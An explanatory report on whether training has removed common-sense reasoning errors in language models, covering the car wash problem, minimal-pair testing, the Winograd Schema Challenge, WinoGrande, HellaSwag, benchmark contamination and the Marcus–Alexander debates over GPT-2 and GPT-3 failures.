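# Common-sense reasoning errors in leading language models: whether training has removed them, and how to test it

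## What common-sense errors are and how training can change them

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far, picks one, and repeats. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. The best models now contribute to formally verified work on famous mathematical problems, but *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) points out that they still occasionally fail at tasks that people find simple. For example, several have advised users to walk to a car wash, which would leave the car at home.

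A common-sense reasoning error is a wrong answer to a question that most adults answer correctly without special knowledge. Researchers wanted to build programs free of such errors long before language models existed. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1958) proposed that a program has common sense if it deduces for itself a wide enough class of immediate consequences from what it is told and what it already knows. In his worked example, a man at his desk at home wants to get to the airport, and the solution is to walk to his car and drive there. *Getting to the Airport*, by Lifschitz, McCain and colleagues, calls this the oldest planning problem in AI.

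McCarthy wrote sixteen premises for the problem. One states that the car is at home, and another allows driving from a place only if the car is at that place and the driver is at the car. A program that works from these premises can't leave the car out, because the deduction fails without it. But McCarthy admitted that he couldn't fully explain how a program would pick those premises out of everything in its memory, and language models go wrong at roughly this step. A user who asks for advice mentions the errand and the distance, but not that the car has to come along. An unstated condition that decides the answer is called a hidden constraint.

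A model sometimes gives a silly answer because it lacks a fact, not because it makes a common-sense error. Asking for the fact on its own can help tell the two apart. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran this check in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, which uses 1,145 requests that can't work as stated, such as fueling a battery-electric car at a gas station, each padded with numbers that suggest a calculation. For cases where a model had noticed the problem but complied anyway, they asked for the relevant fact without the original task, and the model could often supply it.

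Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, examined two open models with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe separated questions with a hidden constraint from questions without one 94.5% of the time in one model and 88.0% in the other, although the models' own answers often ignored the constraint. These figures probably overstate the models' knowledge somewhat, because a probe can partly succeed by picking up differences in wording. Still, both studies suggest that the errors come more from failing to use knowledge than from lacking it.

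Misreading images is a separate problem from common-sense errors. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports a test of six leading models on 85 visual puzzles, including counting tangled loops. The best model scored 10.6%, while three people averaged 96.1%. A model that miscounts loops makes its mistake before any reasoning about the everyday world begins, so a score that mixes such puzzles with written questions is hard to interpret.

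Some common-sense questions have no agreed answer. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, collected judgments from 2,046 people on 4,407 supposedly common-sense statements. Nearly half of the people who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up" disagreed with it. The paper also cites audits of common-sense benchmarks in which new annotators contradicted up to a quarter of the official answers. Test builders can screen out such questions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, had five people judge every version of 141 candidate scenarios. They kept the 100 scenarios that passed several other checks and on which at least four of the five people agreed about the right action.

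### How developers make a model

Most companies keep their training methods secret, but the Allen Institute for AI has published its own in full. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages, scientific papers and code. A shorter stage called midtraining follows, with 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen math, code and question answering. The developers deliberately included some instructions and worked reasoning in this stage. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but is not yet a good assistant.

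Post-training is all the training after a model has learned to predict text. It is shorter than the training before it, taking about nine days for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, compared with about 47. It usually starts with fine-tuning on examples, in which the model learns to imitate sample conversations. Later methods use judgments of the model's own answers or of candidate answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Olmo 3 uses a related method, in which the model learns from pairs of answers to favor the better one.

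Reinforcement learning can also use rewards that need no human rater. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the common method for math and code, where a program checks the answer against a known solution and rewards the model if the two match. For open-ended requests, developers have begun to write rubrics, lists of criteria that a second language model grades one by one. Everyday advice fits neither method neatly. Software can't usually check it, so rewards for math and code affect it only indirectly. But a developer can easily write a batch of everyday questions with fixed answers and add them to the training set, which lets software reward common-sense answers directly.

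Much of the progress since 2024 has come with reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before answering. Olmo 3 Think is an example. Olmo 3 Instruct skips these steps to answer faster, so two models with the same base and almost the same name can behave differently on the same question.

An assistant's answers can also change after training has ended, because the company that runs it usually places a block of instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of the user's message. The company can rewrite these instructions in an afternoon without changing the model itself. If a chatbot stops making an error overnight, a new line in the system prompt may be the reason, and a tester who uses the developer interface with an empty system prompt may still find the error.

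### Why a salient detail can outweigh an unstated condition

Pretraining pushes a model toward what people usually write. People writing about going somewhere 50 meters away mostly describe walking, so a short distance makes "walk" a likely continuation. People rarely write that a car has to be present for someone to wash it, presumably because readers take it for granted. Tang (2026) explains the failures similarly in *BrainBench*, a set of 100 short questions with built-in traps. In Tang's account, a model gives the answer that fits most similar-sounding situations, even when it has the fact that makes that answer wrong in this one.

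Li, Zhang and colleagues measured how the two influences combine. They used seven models with public weights, which let them read off the exact probabilities of "walk" and "drive" instead of collecting sample answers. They asked about errands for which the car must come along (a wash, a full tank, a new tire) at 14 distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers, and about going for coffee at the same distances. Let *s*(*d*) be the logarithm of the probability of "walk" divided by the probability of "drive" at distance *d*, so that a positive value favors walking. If the hidden constraint governed the answer, *s* would be negative at every distance for the car errands, whatever happened with the coffee. What they found was closer to

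*s*(errand, *d*) ≈ *s*(coffee, *d*) + δ,

where δ is a roughly constant negative number. The two curves had much the same shape, with a correlation of at least 0.80 for every model and every errand. The constraint pushed the whole curve down and left its dependence on distance in place. For the car wash, six of the seven models favored walking at short range and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers.

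The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, which favored driving to the car wash at every distance. Its preference for walking was weak even for coffee ten meters away, so a fairly small effect from the constraint was enough to switch its answer to driving. Anyone who had tested it only on the car wash would have concluded that it was reasoning about the car.

Wu and colleagues found that models avoided the trap less often when requests contained more irrelevant numbers. The best model they tested avoided it in only 54.8% of cases, but they built the set by revising and keeping questions that made a strong model fail, so that result is weak evidence of how often people run into such errors in ordinary use.

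### What may have happened when an error disappears

Post-training can change how a model uses what it has already learned. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open base models whether simple statements were true, including some containing "not". Probes of every model's internal activity could distinguish true statements from false ones almost perfectly, but several of the base models answered poorly. Their post-trained versions answered much better.

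In the same study, Laubrock added 2,000 news texts to a model's fine-tuning data, each correctly labeled as written by a person or an AI. The model's answers about newspaper and textbook passages improved, but it now tended to rate human chat messages as more AI-like than the AI ones. This shows that correct training examples can improve answers on similar cases while making answers on slightly less similar cases worse. The models were small and the task was unusual, so the result doesn't tell us what happens to common-sense errors in a leading assistant.

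This is why we distinguish a patch from a general repair. A patch corrects known examples of an error but leaves other errors of the same kind largely unchanged. A general repair corrects the whole kind of error, including on questions the developers never saw. A user who asks only the known questions can't tell the two apart.

Three broad kinds of change could explain either outcome. The model's reasoning may have improved in general, including on everyday questions, through better pretraining or reinforcement learning on other subjects. The developers may have trained it on that kind of question, for example with hundreds of invented errands. Or it may have learned only the one known question, because the question and its answer were widespread on the web when the developers collected their data.

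A question from Tang's set illustrates the difference. Someone needs to get a boat repaired at a dock 100 meters along the shore and can either walk or sail there. The boat has to be at the dock, so the answer is to sail. Suppose this question became famous and a new model answered it correctly. A tester could reword it, using a yacht and a boatyard 80 meters away, or ask a new question of the same kind, such as whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car. The tester could also change one fact to reverse the answer. If the owner only wants to pay the repair bill, walking is the sensible choice. Two questions like these, which differ in one small fact that reverses the correct answer, are called a minimal pair.

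| What happened | Known question | Reworded copy | New question of the same kind | Version whose correct answer is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning improved in general | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| The developers trained the model on that kind of question | Right | Right | Usually right | Wrong if the training examples all had the same answer; usually right if they included both |
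| The model learned the known question | Right | Right for close copies, less often as the wording moves away | Wrong about as often as before | Usually wrong, because the learned answer comes back |

The column for the known question has the same entry in every row, so a correct answer to that question can't distinguish between the explanations. This is a problem because nearly everybody uses that test.

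The reversed version is the most informative, and Li, Zhang and colleagues report results for ten models on their 100 validated pairs. People chose the cautious action (to drive, to sail) in 96.5% of their ratings where the hidden constraint applied and in 9.8% where one edited fact had removed it. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it every time the constraint applied, but also 18% of the time when it did not. GPT-5.4 chose it 92% and 31% of the time, respectively. DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 99% and 12%, was about as good as the people. The human figures slightly overstate people's accuracy, because the researchers used the same ratings to decide which scenarios to keep in the test.

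So most of these models lean toward the cautious answer, and some of their correct answers are partly due to that lean. Training on one-sided examples or a habit of caution learned from human raters would produce it, and the results are not enough to tell which did.

The rows of the table also overlap in practice. If developers train a model on a large and varied set of errands, with both answers represented, they may well fix that kind of error in general, and the model would then pass all four tests. Only unrelated kinds of questions could show whether its reasoning had improved more widely. A model's answers also vary from one try to the next, so a single wrong answer to a reworded copy of a question is weak evidence. Li, Zhang and colleagues asked each model each question seven times.

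### Why outsiders have to infer the cause

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can happen unintentionally when a question spreads on social media, people post the answer with explanations, and the next collection of web pages includes those posts. The direct way to check for it would be to search the training data for the question.

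Anyone can run the search on Olmo 3 because Ettinger and colleagues released the data for every stage, which is unusual. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025), a yearly survey of how much developers disclose, found that companies were most opaque about training data, computing power, and how people use their models after release. It also lists poor reporting of the overlap between training and test material as a concern.

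Publishing a model's weights doesn't solve this. Ettinger and colleagues note that most research into checkable rewards uses open-weight models released without their pretraining and midtraining data, and that contamination has already confused that research. In some experiments, spurious rewards, unrelated to whether an answer was right, improved test scores as much as true ones did. If the model's earlier training data included the test, reinforcement learning had little to add and may only have brought out answers the model had already learned.

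People outside the companies can therefore judge the leading assistants only by their behavior. They can ask the variants and compare the pattern of answers with the table, but their conclusion will only be probable.

### Three positions

One view is that general progress has removed most of these errors. Tang found that accuracy on the BrainBench questions rose from 39.7% for GPT-4o to 70.7% for GPT-5.4. The team behind SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, has struck out the statement on its website that people beat every model. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, IBM scientist Chris Hay says the models that fail are typically small or have "thinking" switched off. The best current evidence probably comes from Kelly and colleagues, whose five best models answered 96% to 98% of elementary questions correctly on a single try. The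 average fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer a whole family of related questions correctly on every try.

Others think that models learn the answers to publicized questions, from developers or from the web, but still fail new questions of the same kind. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the blogger Scott Alexander debated this about GPT-2 and GPT-3. Hay's colleague Marina Danilevsky makes a version of the claim in the same IBM article. She says models no longer fail the car wash question because it was on Reddit: "It's been learned." She may be right, but she offers no evidence from training data, and a model whose reasoning had improved would give the same answer.

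The remaining objection is that many of the questions are unfair and that people fail them too. IBM quotes one response to the car wash question: "Stupid and unclear example." Nguyen and colleagues found that people disagree about what is obvious far more than test designers tend to assume, which lends the objection some support. The nine people who took SimpleBench also averaged only 83.7%. This is a good objection to a badly screened test, but it is much weaker against the questions that Li, Zhang and colleagues kept, where at least four out of five people had agreed on what to do.

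## The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense made entirely of minimal pairs. It was an alternative to the Turing Test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) objected that the Turing Test rewards deception and that two judges can read the same transcript and disagree. They wanted questions that ordinary English speakers could answer at once and that a computer could grade.

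Their first example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." People understand "it" to mean the trophy. If "big" is replaced with "small", they understand it to mean the suitcase. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences like these, which differ in one or two words and contain a pronoun that could refer to either of two things. Changing those words changes which one the pronoun refers to. The name comes from Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis included a pair about councilmen who refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared, or advocated, violence.

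Levesque and colleagues thought the pairing would defeat programs that rely on word statistics. In another of their schemas, Joan thanks Susan for all the help she had "given" or "received". The two words appear in much the same contexts, so counting which words tend to occur together doesn't help a program switch its answer from Susan to Joan. Any other clue, such as which noun is nearest the pronoun, favors the same answer in both sentences, so it is wrong in one of them. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a program that relies on such a clue should average 50%.

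"The Winograd Schema Challenge" rejects schemas that can be solved by word association. In a sentence where a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going fast, the word "racecar" already suggests speed, so the paper replaces the racecar with a delivery truck. The paper calls the resulting schemas "Google-proof", assuming that nobody has posted the answers online.

### From guessing to 90 percent

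Davis wrote most of the schemas himself in the summer of 2010, at about three an hour, and the usual version of the test has only 273 sentences. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that some of Davis's colleagues had doubts from the start. Douglas Hofstadter warned him in a 2011 email that engineers would find "clever tricks" for this narrow problem without addressing the problem of understanding. Ed Hovy predicted that a smart graduate student with the right resources could solve it.

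For years, no system came close to passing the challenge. At the only competition, in 2016, six systems attempted a qualifying round of 60 pronoun questions, and the best answered 58% correctly. Most of the others contained hand-coded knowledge for examples the organizers had already published, and they did no better than chance on new ones.

Language models quickly raised scores on the challenge. The simplest method replaces the pronoun with each candidate and picks the sentence that is more probable under the model. Fine-tuning on similar pronoun questions raised scores further. Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, built one of the fine-tuned systems, much as Hovy had predicted.

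| Year | System | Score on the 273 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Custom language models, no fine-tuning | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, no fine-tuning | 70.7% |
| 2019 | BERT, fine-tuned on pronoun questions (Kocijan's system) | 72.5% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned on 1,886 questions written by students | 83.1% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned on about 42,000 crowdsourced questions | 90.1% |

People scored 92.1% and 96.5% in two studies. The last two rows use the same language model, so the 7-point gain between them comes from the fine-tuning questions.

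### WinoGrande

In *WinoGrande* (2019), Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues produced the 90.1% result while building a harder test. They suspected that models were exploiting accidental patterns, and in some of the original schemas, word associations did give away the answer, which the schemas' creators had tried to avoid. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed. People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees. Trichelair and colleagues, whose *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018) had questioned the high scores, identified 37 such sentences among the 273, according to Kocijan and colleagues.

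For WinoGrande, the researchers first paid crowd workers to write twin sentences. Each worker had to use a word from a randomly chosen how-to article, which kept the topics varied, and twins had to share at least 70% of their words. This produced 77,000 questions. Three other workers then tried each one. The researchers kept a question if most of the three answered correctly, they agreed that it was unambiguous, and they couldn't answer it from the few words around the pronoun. About 53,000 questions met these conditions.

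An algorithm called AFLite then looked for patterns too subtle for people to notice. This is a form of adversarial filtering, which uses a model to find and remove questions that are too easy. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, discard those, and use the model to turn each remaining question into a list of numbers that represents it.
2. Train 64 very simple classifiers on these numbers, each on a different random set of 10,000 questions, and have each one predict the answers to the rest.
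3. Score every question by the share of those predictions that were right. Among questions that score at least 75%, remove the 500 with the highest scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until fewer than 500 questions qualify for removal.

If a very simple classifier can reliably pick the answer, the question probably contains a giveaway. In one pair that AFLite flagged, a monkey loves the balls but ignores the blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. A program can answer both by matching the pleasant word to the thing the monkey likes. The final set had 12,282 questions. Choosing questions by how hard they are for one model also has drawbacks.

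On the new test, RoBERTa scored 79.1% and people scored 94.0%. RoBERTa reached 74.7% when trained on 10,234 questions from the unfiltered training set, but did no better than chance when trained on the 9,248 filtered questions. So it seems to have learned mostly from questions that AFLite had removed. Those questions may have taught it shortcuts that still worked on the test, or the filtered questions may have been too hard to learn from.

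The training helped somewhat on tasks other than resolving pronouns. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, RoBERTa scored 86.4% after training on COPA's own examples alone and 90.6% after training on WinoGrande first. Sakaguchi and colleagues warned that gains like this might partly reflect accidental patterns in the older tests.

WinoGrande didn't stay hard for long. Kocijan and colleagues report that a fine-tuned system called UNICORN reached 91.2%. General-purpose models have done well too. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 80.2% for the largest Llama 2 model and 87.5% for GPT-4 with a few examples in its prompt.

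Kocijan and colleagues also found that many of the filtered questions weren't proper Winograd schemas. In one, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the question is which of them had terrible nerves, which can be answered by word association alone. AFLite also often removed one twin and kept the other. By their count, 56% of the remaining questions have no twin and so lack the protection that pairing was supposed to give.

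### Scoring both halves of a pair

Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) edited the original schemas in ways that hardly affect human understanding, such as replacing a word with a synonym or switching the characters' gender. They report in *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations* that these changes affected the models' answers more than people's.

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, gave credit only when a model got both halves of a pair right, which lowers the expected score for guessing from 50% to 25%. Under this scoring, a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on WinoGrande fell from 89.7% to 79.4% on the original schemas. Randomly scattered mistakes would cause a drop of about that size, so the drop alone isn't evidence that the model used a shortcut. The two scores imply that the model got 108 of the 136 pairs fully right. In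 the other 28, it picked the same noun both times, although the changed word should have switched its answer.

On WinoGrande questions that still had their twins, the model scored 71.5% on single sentences and 58.5% on pairs. It scored 78.3% on single sentences across the whole development set, which implies about 84% on the questions without a twin, so those were clearly easier.

The researchers also deleted the two nouns from each sentence, leaving fragments like "doesn't fit into because it is too large". Nobody can answer these sensibly, so a model should do no better than chance. RoBERTa still got both halves right for 40% of the original schemas and 31% of the WinoGrande pairs, which suggests that the original test contained more unintended clues to the answers. Contamination may also have contributed. Elazar and colleagues found signs that RoBERTa had memorized the trophy sentence,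 and they note that GPT-3's training data included some of the schemas.

The researchers tested six models without fine-tuning them on pronoun questions, and none beat guessing on the WinoGrande pairs. They concluded that models had learned much of the skill from the fine-tuning examples, and that no training set could teach all of common sense one example at a time. The first conclusion fits the models they tested, but GPT-4's later score makes it doubtful for larger ones. However, that score counts single sentences rather than pairs.

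### A solved test and an open question

Two of the test's three creators, Davis and Morgenstern, helped write *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. In it, they say the test was easy for people and easy to grade, as they had intended, but wasn't an adequate test of common-sense reasoning. They had assumed that because people use everyday knowledge to work out what a pronoun refers to, a program would have to do the same.

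Their explanation uses the trophy example. People use the fact that a large object won't fit into a small container when they load a van or follow a film, as well as when they interpret a pronoun. A model fine-tuned on pronoun questions may be able to use the fact only for those questions. Models that chose the right noun also often failed to select the correct explanation for it. Kocijan and colleagues doubt that requiring explanations would have saved the test, because nobody had a clear way to grade them.

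Models solved the benchmark, but this did not show whether they had common sense. A model could score 90% because it had common sense or because it had become good at resolving pronouns. RoBERTa had trained on tens of thousands of pronoun questions, so testing which explanation was right would have required other kinds of questions. The further claim that models still lacked common sense was based on other failures of the models of that time, so it is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

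Elazar takes a stricter view in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, telling the journalist Ananya that a good score on a dataset shows only that the model does well on that dataset. This is probably too strict, given the gain on COPA, but it's a sensible starting assumption when a model has trained on thousands of similar questions.

### HellaSwag

HellaSwag, another common-sense test from 2019, has worse problems. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built it after BERT scored over 86% on its predecessor, SWAG, where earlier models had scored below 60%. Each question gives the start of a video description or a how-to article and four possible continuations, one of which is real. An early GPT model wrote the other three, and adversarial filtering kept those that a language model rated as plausible but people found nonsensical. The aim was a test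 on which people would score about 95% and the models of the day below 50%.

Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues ran ten open models on HellaSwag with the opening text deleted (*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, 2025). On average, 68% of the answers stayed the same. All ten models got the same 18% of questions right without that text.

The wrong endings are probably the reason. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash review all 10,042 questions in the public set that developers normally use, and compared a sample of its judgments with those of people. The model flagged wildly implausible wrong endings in 85% of the questions, including one that recommends car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". A model can therefore do well by choosing the best-written ending.

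Contamination doesn't explain the result well, because many of the unchanged answers were wrong, and a model that had memorized the test would have got them right. But the 68% depends partly on the method. Most of the models were small, and the researchers usually measured the probability of each of the four endings separately, then compared them. When they showed all four endings together to two larger models, 70% of Qwen 2.5's answers stayed the same, but only 50% of OLMo 2's did.

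WinoGrande did much better in the same check. With the sentence removed, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell from 58.9% to 49.8%, which is chance, because single-word answers contain few clues about which one is correct.

Developers still report HellaSwag scores for new models, including Olmo 3, so it matters whether its questions have leaked into training data. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave four recent base models a question from a test and let them keep writing, to see whether they would reproduce other questions from it. One model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 85% of the science test OpenBookQA, with answers. None of the four reproduced a full HellaSwag question, though this doesn't prove that they never saw one. All four reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande, but the researchers don't count that as evidence of leakage, because a model that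 sees one of a pair of twin questions can write the other by changing a word.

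## Published lists of GPT-2 and GPT-3 errors

While researchers built benchmarks with thousands of questions, critics published short lists of failures that anyone could retest on the next model. The best-known lists come from Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, a co-creator of the Winograd Schema Challenge. In January 2020 Marcus had GPT-2 complete sentences he had started. It gave "five trophies" as the total of two trophies and another one, and it wrote that someone who drinks hydrochloric acid by the bottle will probably "get sick of it fast". Marcus concluded that learning to predict text had given the model only superficial and unreliable knowledge.

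GPT-3, roughly a hundred times bigger, came out a few months later. Marcus and Davis showed it failing in similar ways in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (MIT Technology Review, 2020). In one prompt, a very thirsty person with a bad cold absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 had the person drink it and added, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 suggested cutting the door in half with a table saw.

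*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists all 157 runs of about 80 prompts, most of which were run at two settings. Douglas Summers-Stay ran the prompts because OpenAI hadn't given Marcus and Davis access. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. We can infer little from these counts about how often GPT-3 failed in ordinary use, because Marcus and Davis designed the prompts to be hard and dropped any that a game running on a version of GPT-3 handled sensibly.

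### Gary Smith's allegation

The economist Gary Smith published his own list in January 2022. He had asked GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes and got contradictory answers, including "That depends. Do you have a TV?" In Mind Matters' *The AI Illusion* (2022), he reports that he asked twice more on March 18 and was advised against it both times. He also reports getting sensible answers to the table prompt and another from Marcus and Davis's list.

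Smith then made up new questions. GPT-3 answered that a banana is easier to catch than an angry cat because bananas are smaller, and it didn't choose between a match and a bat for starting a campfire. The next day it gave the cat's agility as the reason, and it chose the match. But when Smith asked whether a box or a match is better for starting a fire, its response was that there was "no definitive answer".

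Smith had read in OpenAI's documentation that about 40 contractors labeled the data for fine-tuning InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3. He inferred that they were correcting bad answers by hand, and took the failure on the reworded fire question as confirmation.

OpenAI had described a way of producing training data. According to its paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), contractors wrote the prompts for the first InstructGPT model, and most later prompts came from people using early versions. This description does not mention contractors rewriting answers to individual users. When the reporter Katyanna Quach asked the company, it replied that it "does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers". The statistician Andrew Gelman had publicized the allegation in *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022). He added the denial to his post, and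 Smith wrote "I was mistaken" in the comments.

The overnight change that puzzled Smith probably happened because he used a different version of GPT-3 each day. One commenter pointed out that the March 18 answers matched an older version, text-davinci-001, and the March 19 answers matched a newer one, text-davinci-002. Others attributed the change to randomness in GPT-3's answers, but Smith said that he had got the same answer repeatedly on each day. On March 28 he got an evasive answer to a question that GPT-3 had answered well on March 19, which would be unlikely if someone had permanently corrected the answer by hand.

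A switch between versions explains the timing, but not why the newer version was better. OpenAI trained on prompts that users had submitted, which could have included published questions, but nobody has shown that they included Smith's.

### Does size remove the errors?

In June 2022 Scott Alexander tested a newer version of GPT-3 on prompts that GPT-2 and the earlier GPT-3 had failed. *My Bet* reports that it got five to seven of nine GPT-2 prompts right, depending on how strictly one grades, and Alexander gave it 4.5 points out of 6 on the GPT-3 prompts. It now counted three trophies, and its answer for getting the table through the doorway was to take the legs off. Alexander argued that the deficiencies Marcus pointed out were each "corrected within a year or two", and that bigger models would keep removing such deficiencies.

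He also tried a similar example alongside each prompt to check whether OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand, and concluded that it hadn't. The check was sensible, but he didn't list the extra examples or their answers.

Alexander attributed some of the failures to the prompts. GPT-3 continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". Alexander pointed out that Americans seldom tell each other they are fluent in English, so Spanish is a reasonable guess for a program that continues text. When he asked it to complete a sentence about the person's most likely first language, it wrote "English".

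However, the retest was weak evidence about the effect of size. Alexander called the newer GPT-3 bigger, but the change OpenAI had described was post-training on human examples and ratings, which doesn't enlarge a model. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, an earlier retest on the forum LessWrong, is somewhat more relevant. It put Marcus's GPT-2 examples to GPT-3 as questions for the physicist Stephen Hawking, and GPT-3 handled all of them well, though addressing the questions to Hawking may also have helped.

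In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but he objected that fixing the listed examples left general problems, such as poor physical and social reasoning, unsolved. He and Davis could still easily make the models fail. He added that OpenAI might have trained on the published examples, which outsiders couldn't check because it kept its training data secret.

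In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) reran their whole list on text-davinci-002. The answers were less bizarre than in 2020, but the success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%. They pointed out that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. For example, GPT-3 had correctly worked out in 2020 that six frogs on a log become seven if two leave and three join, but in 2022 it answered five. Because the answers are partly random, some old failures would also turn into successes on a second try even if the model hadn't changed.

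The list's groups of similar prompts are the best evidence for Marcus's side. GPT-3 now answered correctly that a teaspoon of bleach would ruin a glass of cranberry juice, but it wrote that with suntan lotion the juice "still smells and tastes the same". It failed all four versions of a prompt about a restaurant that serves soup without a spoon. But the grading was strict. One soup answer failed only because it suggested asking for a fork as an alternative. Four of the 32 failures were on questions about what an astronaut on the Moon sees during an eclipse, which many adults would get wrong.

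Davis's *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022) lists new failures. He describes them as "somewhat cherry-picked" but says they represent most of what he tried. In one example that Marcus quotes, GPT-3 estimated that a cow that died yesterday would be alive again in nine months.

Alexander made his best argument, which doesn't depend on the retest, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*. He pointed out that each GPT model had solved more problems than the last, and that Marcus couldn't name a kind of reasoning problem that no future version would solve. Errors in a small model are therefore poor evidence of what a much bigger one can't do. He also asked a five-year-old the same questions. The child got 73% right and GPT-3 got 63%. He argued that five-year-olds also reason badly, even though they aren't missing a part of the brain that adults have.

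### New cognitive reflection questions

Both sides were arguing about prompts that had been on the web for up to two years. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) avoided this problem by using new questions, most of them based on the cognitive reflection test, a set of short sums with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 by itself. The correct answer is 5 cents, which is half of what is left after subtracting the difference from the total.

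Earlier studies had used the three original questions, whose answers were probably in the training data. The researchers prepared 50 new versions of each:

- Price questions, like the one about the bat and the ball.
- Rate questions. If 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, 100 machines make 100 widgets in 5 minutes, not 100.
- Doubling questions. If a patch of lily pads doubles daily and covers a lake in 48 days, it covers half the lake in 47 days, not 24.

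They added 50 "semantic illusions", questions that need no math but contain a false premise, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills. If a model's answer accepted the premise, the researchers asked separately for the relevant fact, and they counted the original answer as a trap answer only if the model then stated the fact correctly. They also gave 455 people one question of each of the four types. The paper first appeared in 2022, and a later version added the ChatGPT models.

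| | Sums: correct | Sums: trap answer | False premises: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 26% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 18% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 74% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 88% |

GPT-3 could usually do the arithmetic these questions require. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, reworded a similar set of questions to remove the traps, for instance by leaving out the phrase "more than". GPT-3 then correctly answered 100% of the price questions, 86% of the rate questions and 98% of the doubling questions.

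Unlike GPT-3, the ChatGPT models usually wrote out their working, but this explains only part of the difference. When Hagendorff and colleagues told them to give the shortest possible answer, ChatGPT-4 still got 88% of the sums right, and ChatGPT-3.5's score didn't change significantly.

These results are stronger evidence of real improvement than Alexander's retest, because a model can't answer a new question by recalling a published answer to it. There were also enough questions to make chance an unlikely explanation, and the researchers tested every model on the same set, not just on the questions its predecessor got wrong.

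But even if the questions are new, the models may have been trained on others of the same kind. Some of the sums are close copies of the original, including one in which a boat and a potato cost $110 together and the boat costs $100 more. GPT-3 also picked up the method quickly from solved examples in its prompt. Two examples raised its accuracy on rate questions from 2% to 92%, and seven raised its accuracy on doubling questions from 12% to 92%. The researchers think it likely that the ChatGPT models had seen enough similar sums in training to answer them without working them out.

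This explanation is less likely for the false premises, because no single formula answers them all. A model has to correct the claim that whales have gills in one question and the claim that the Sagrada Família is in Madrid in another. Training might still have taught the models to check for false premises in general, which would be a general repair of this kind of error. It could also have made them too ready to reject true premises. The study couldn't detect this because it had no matching questions with true premises, such as where sharks have their gills.

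Most people got the sums wrong, so getting one wrong isn't really a common-sense error. The study shows that the newer models were much better at avoiding a tempting wrong answer, which the car wash question also requires.

### How the forecasts have fared

Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. Alexander declined because he expected the same. He forecast a 66% chance that, before 2030, a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning and might, for example, do better at it than a ten-year-old.

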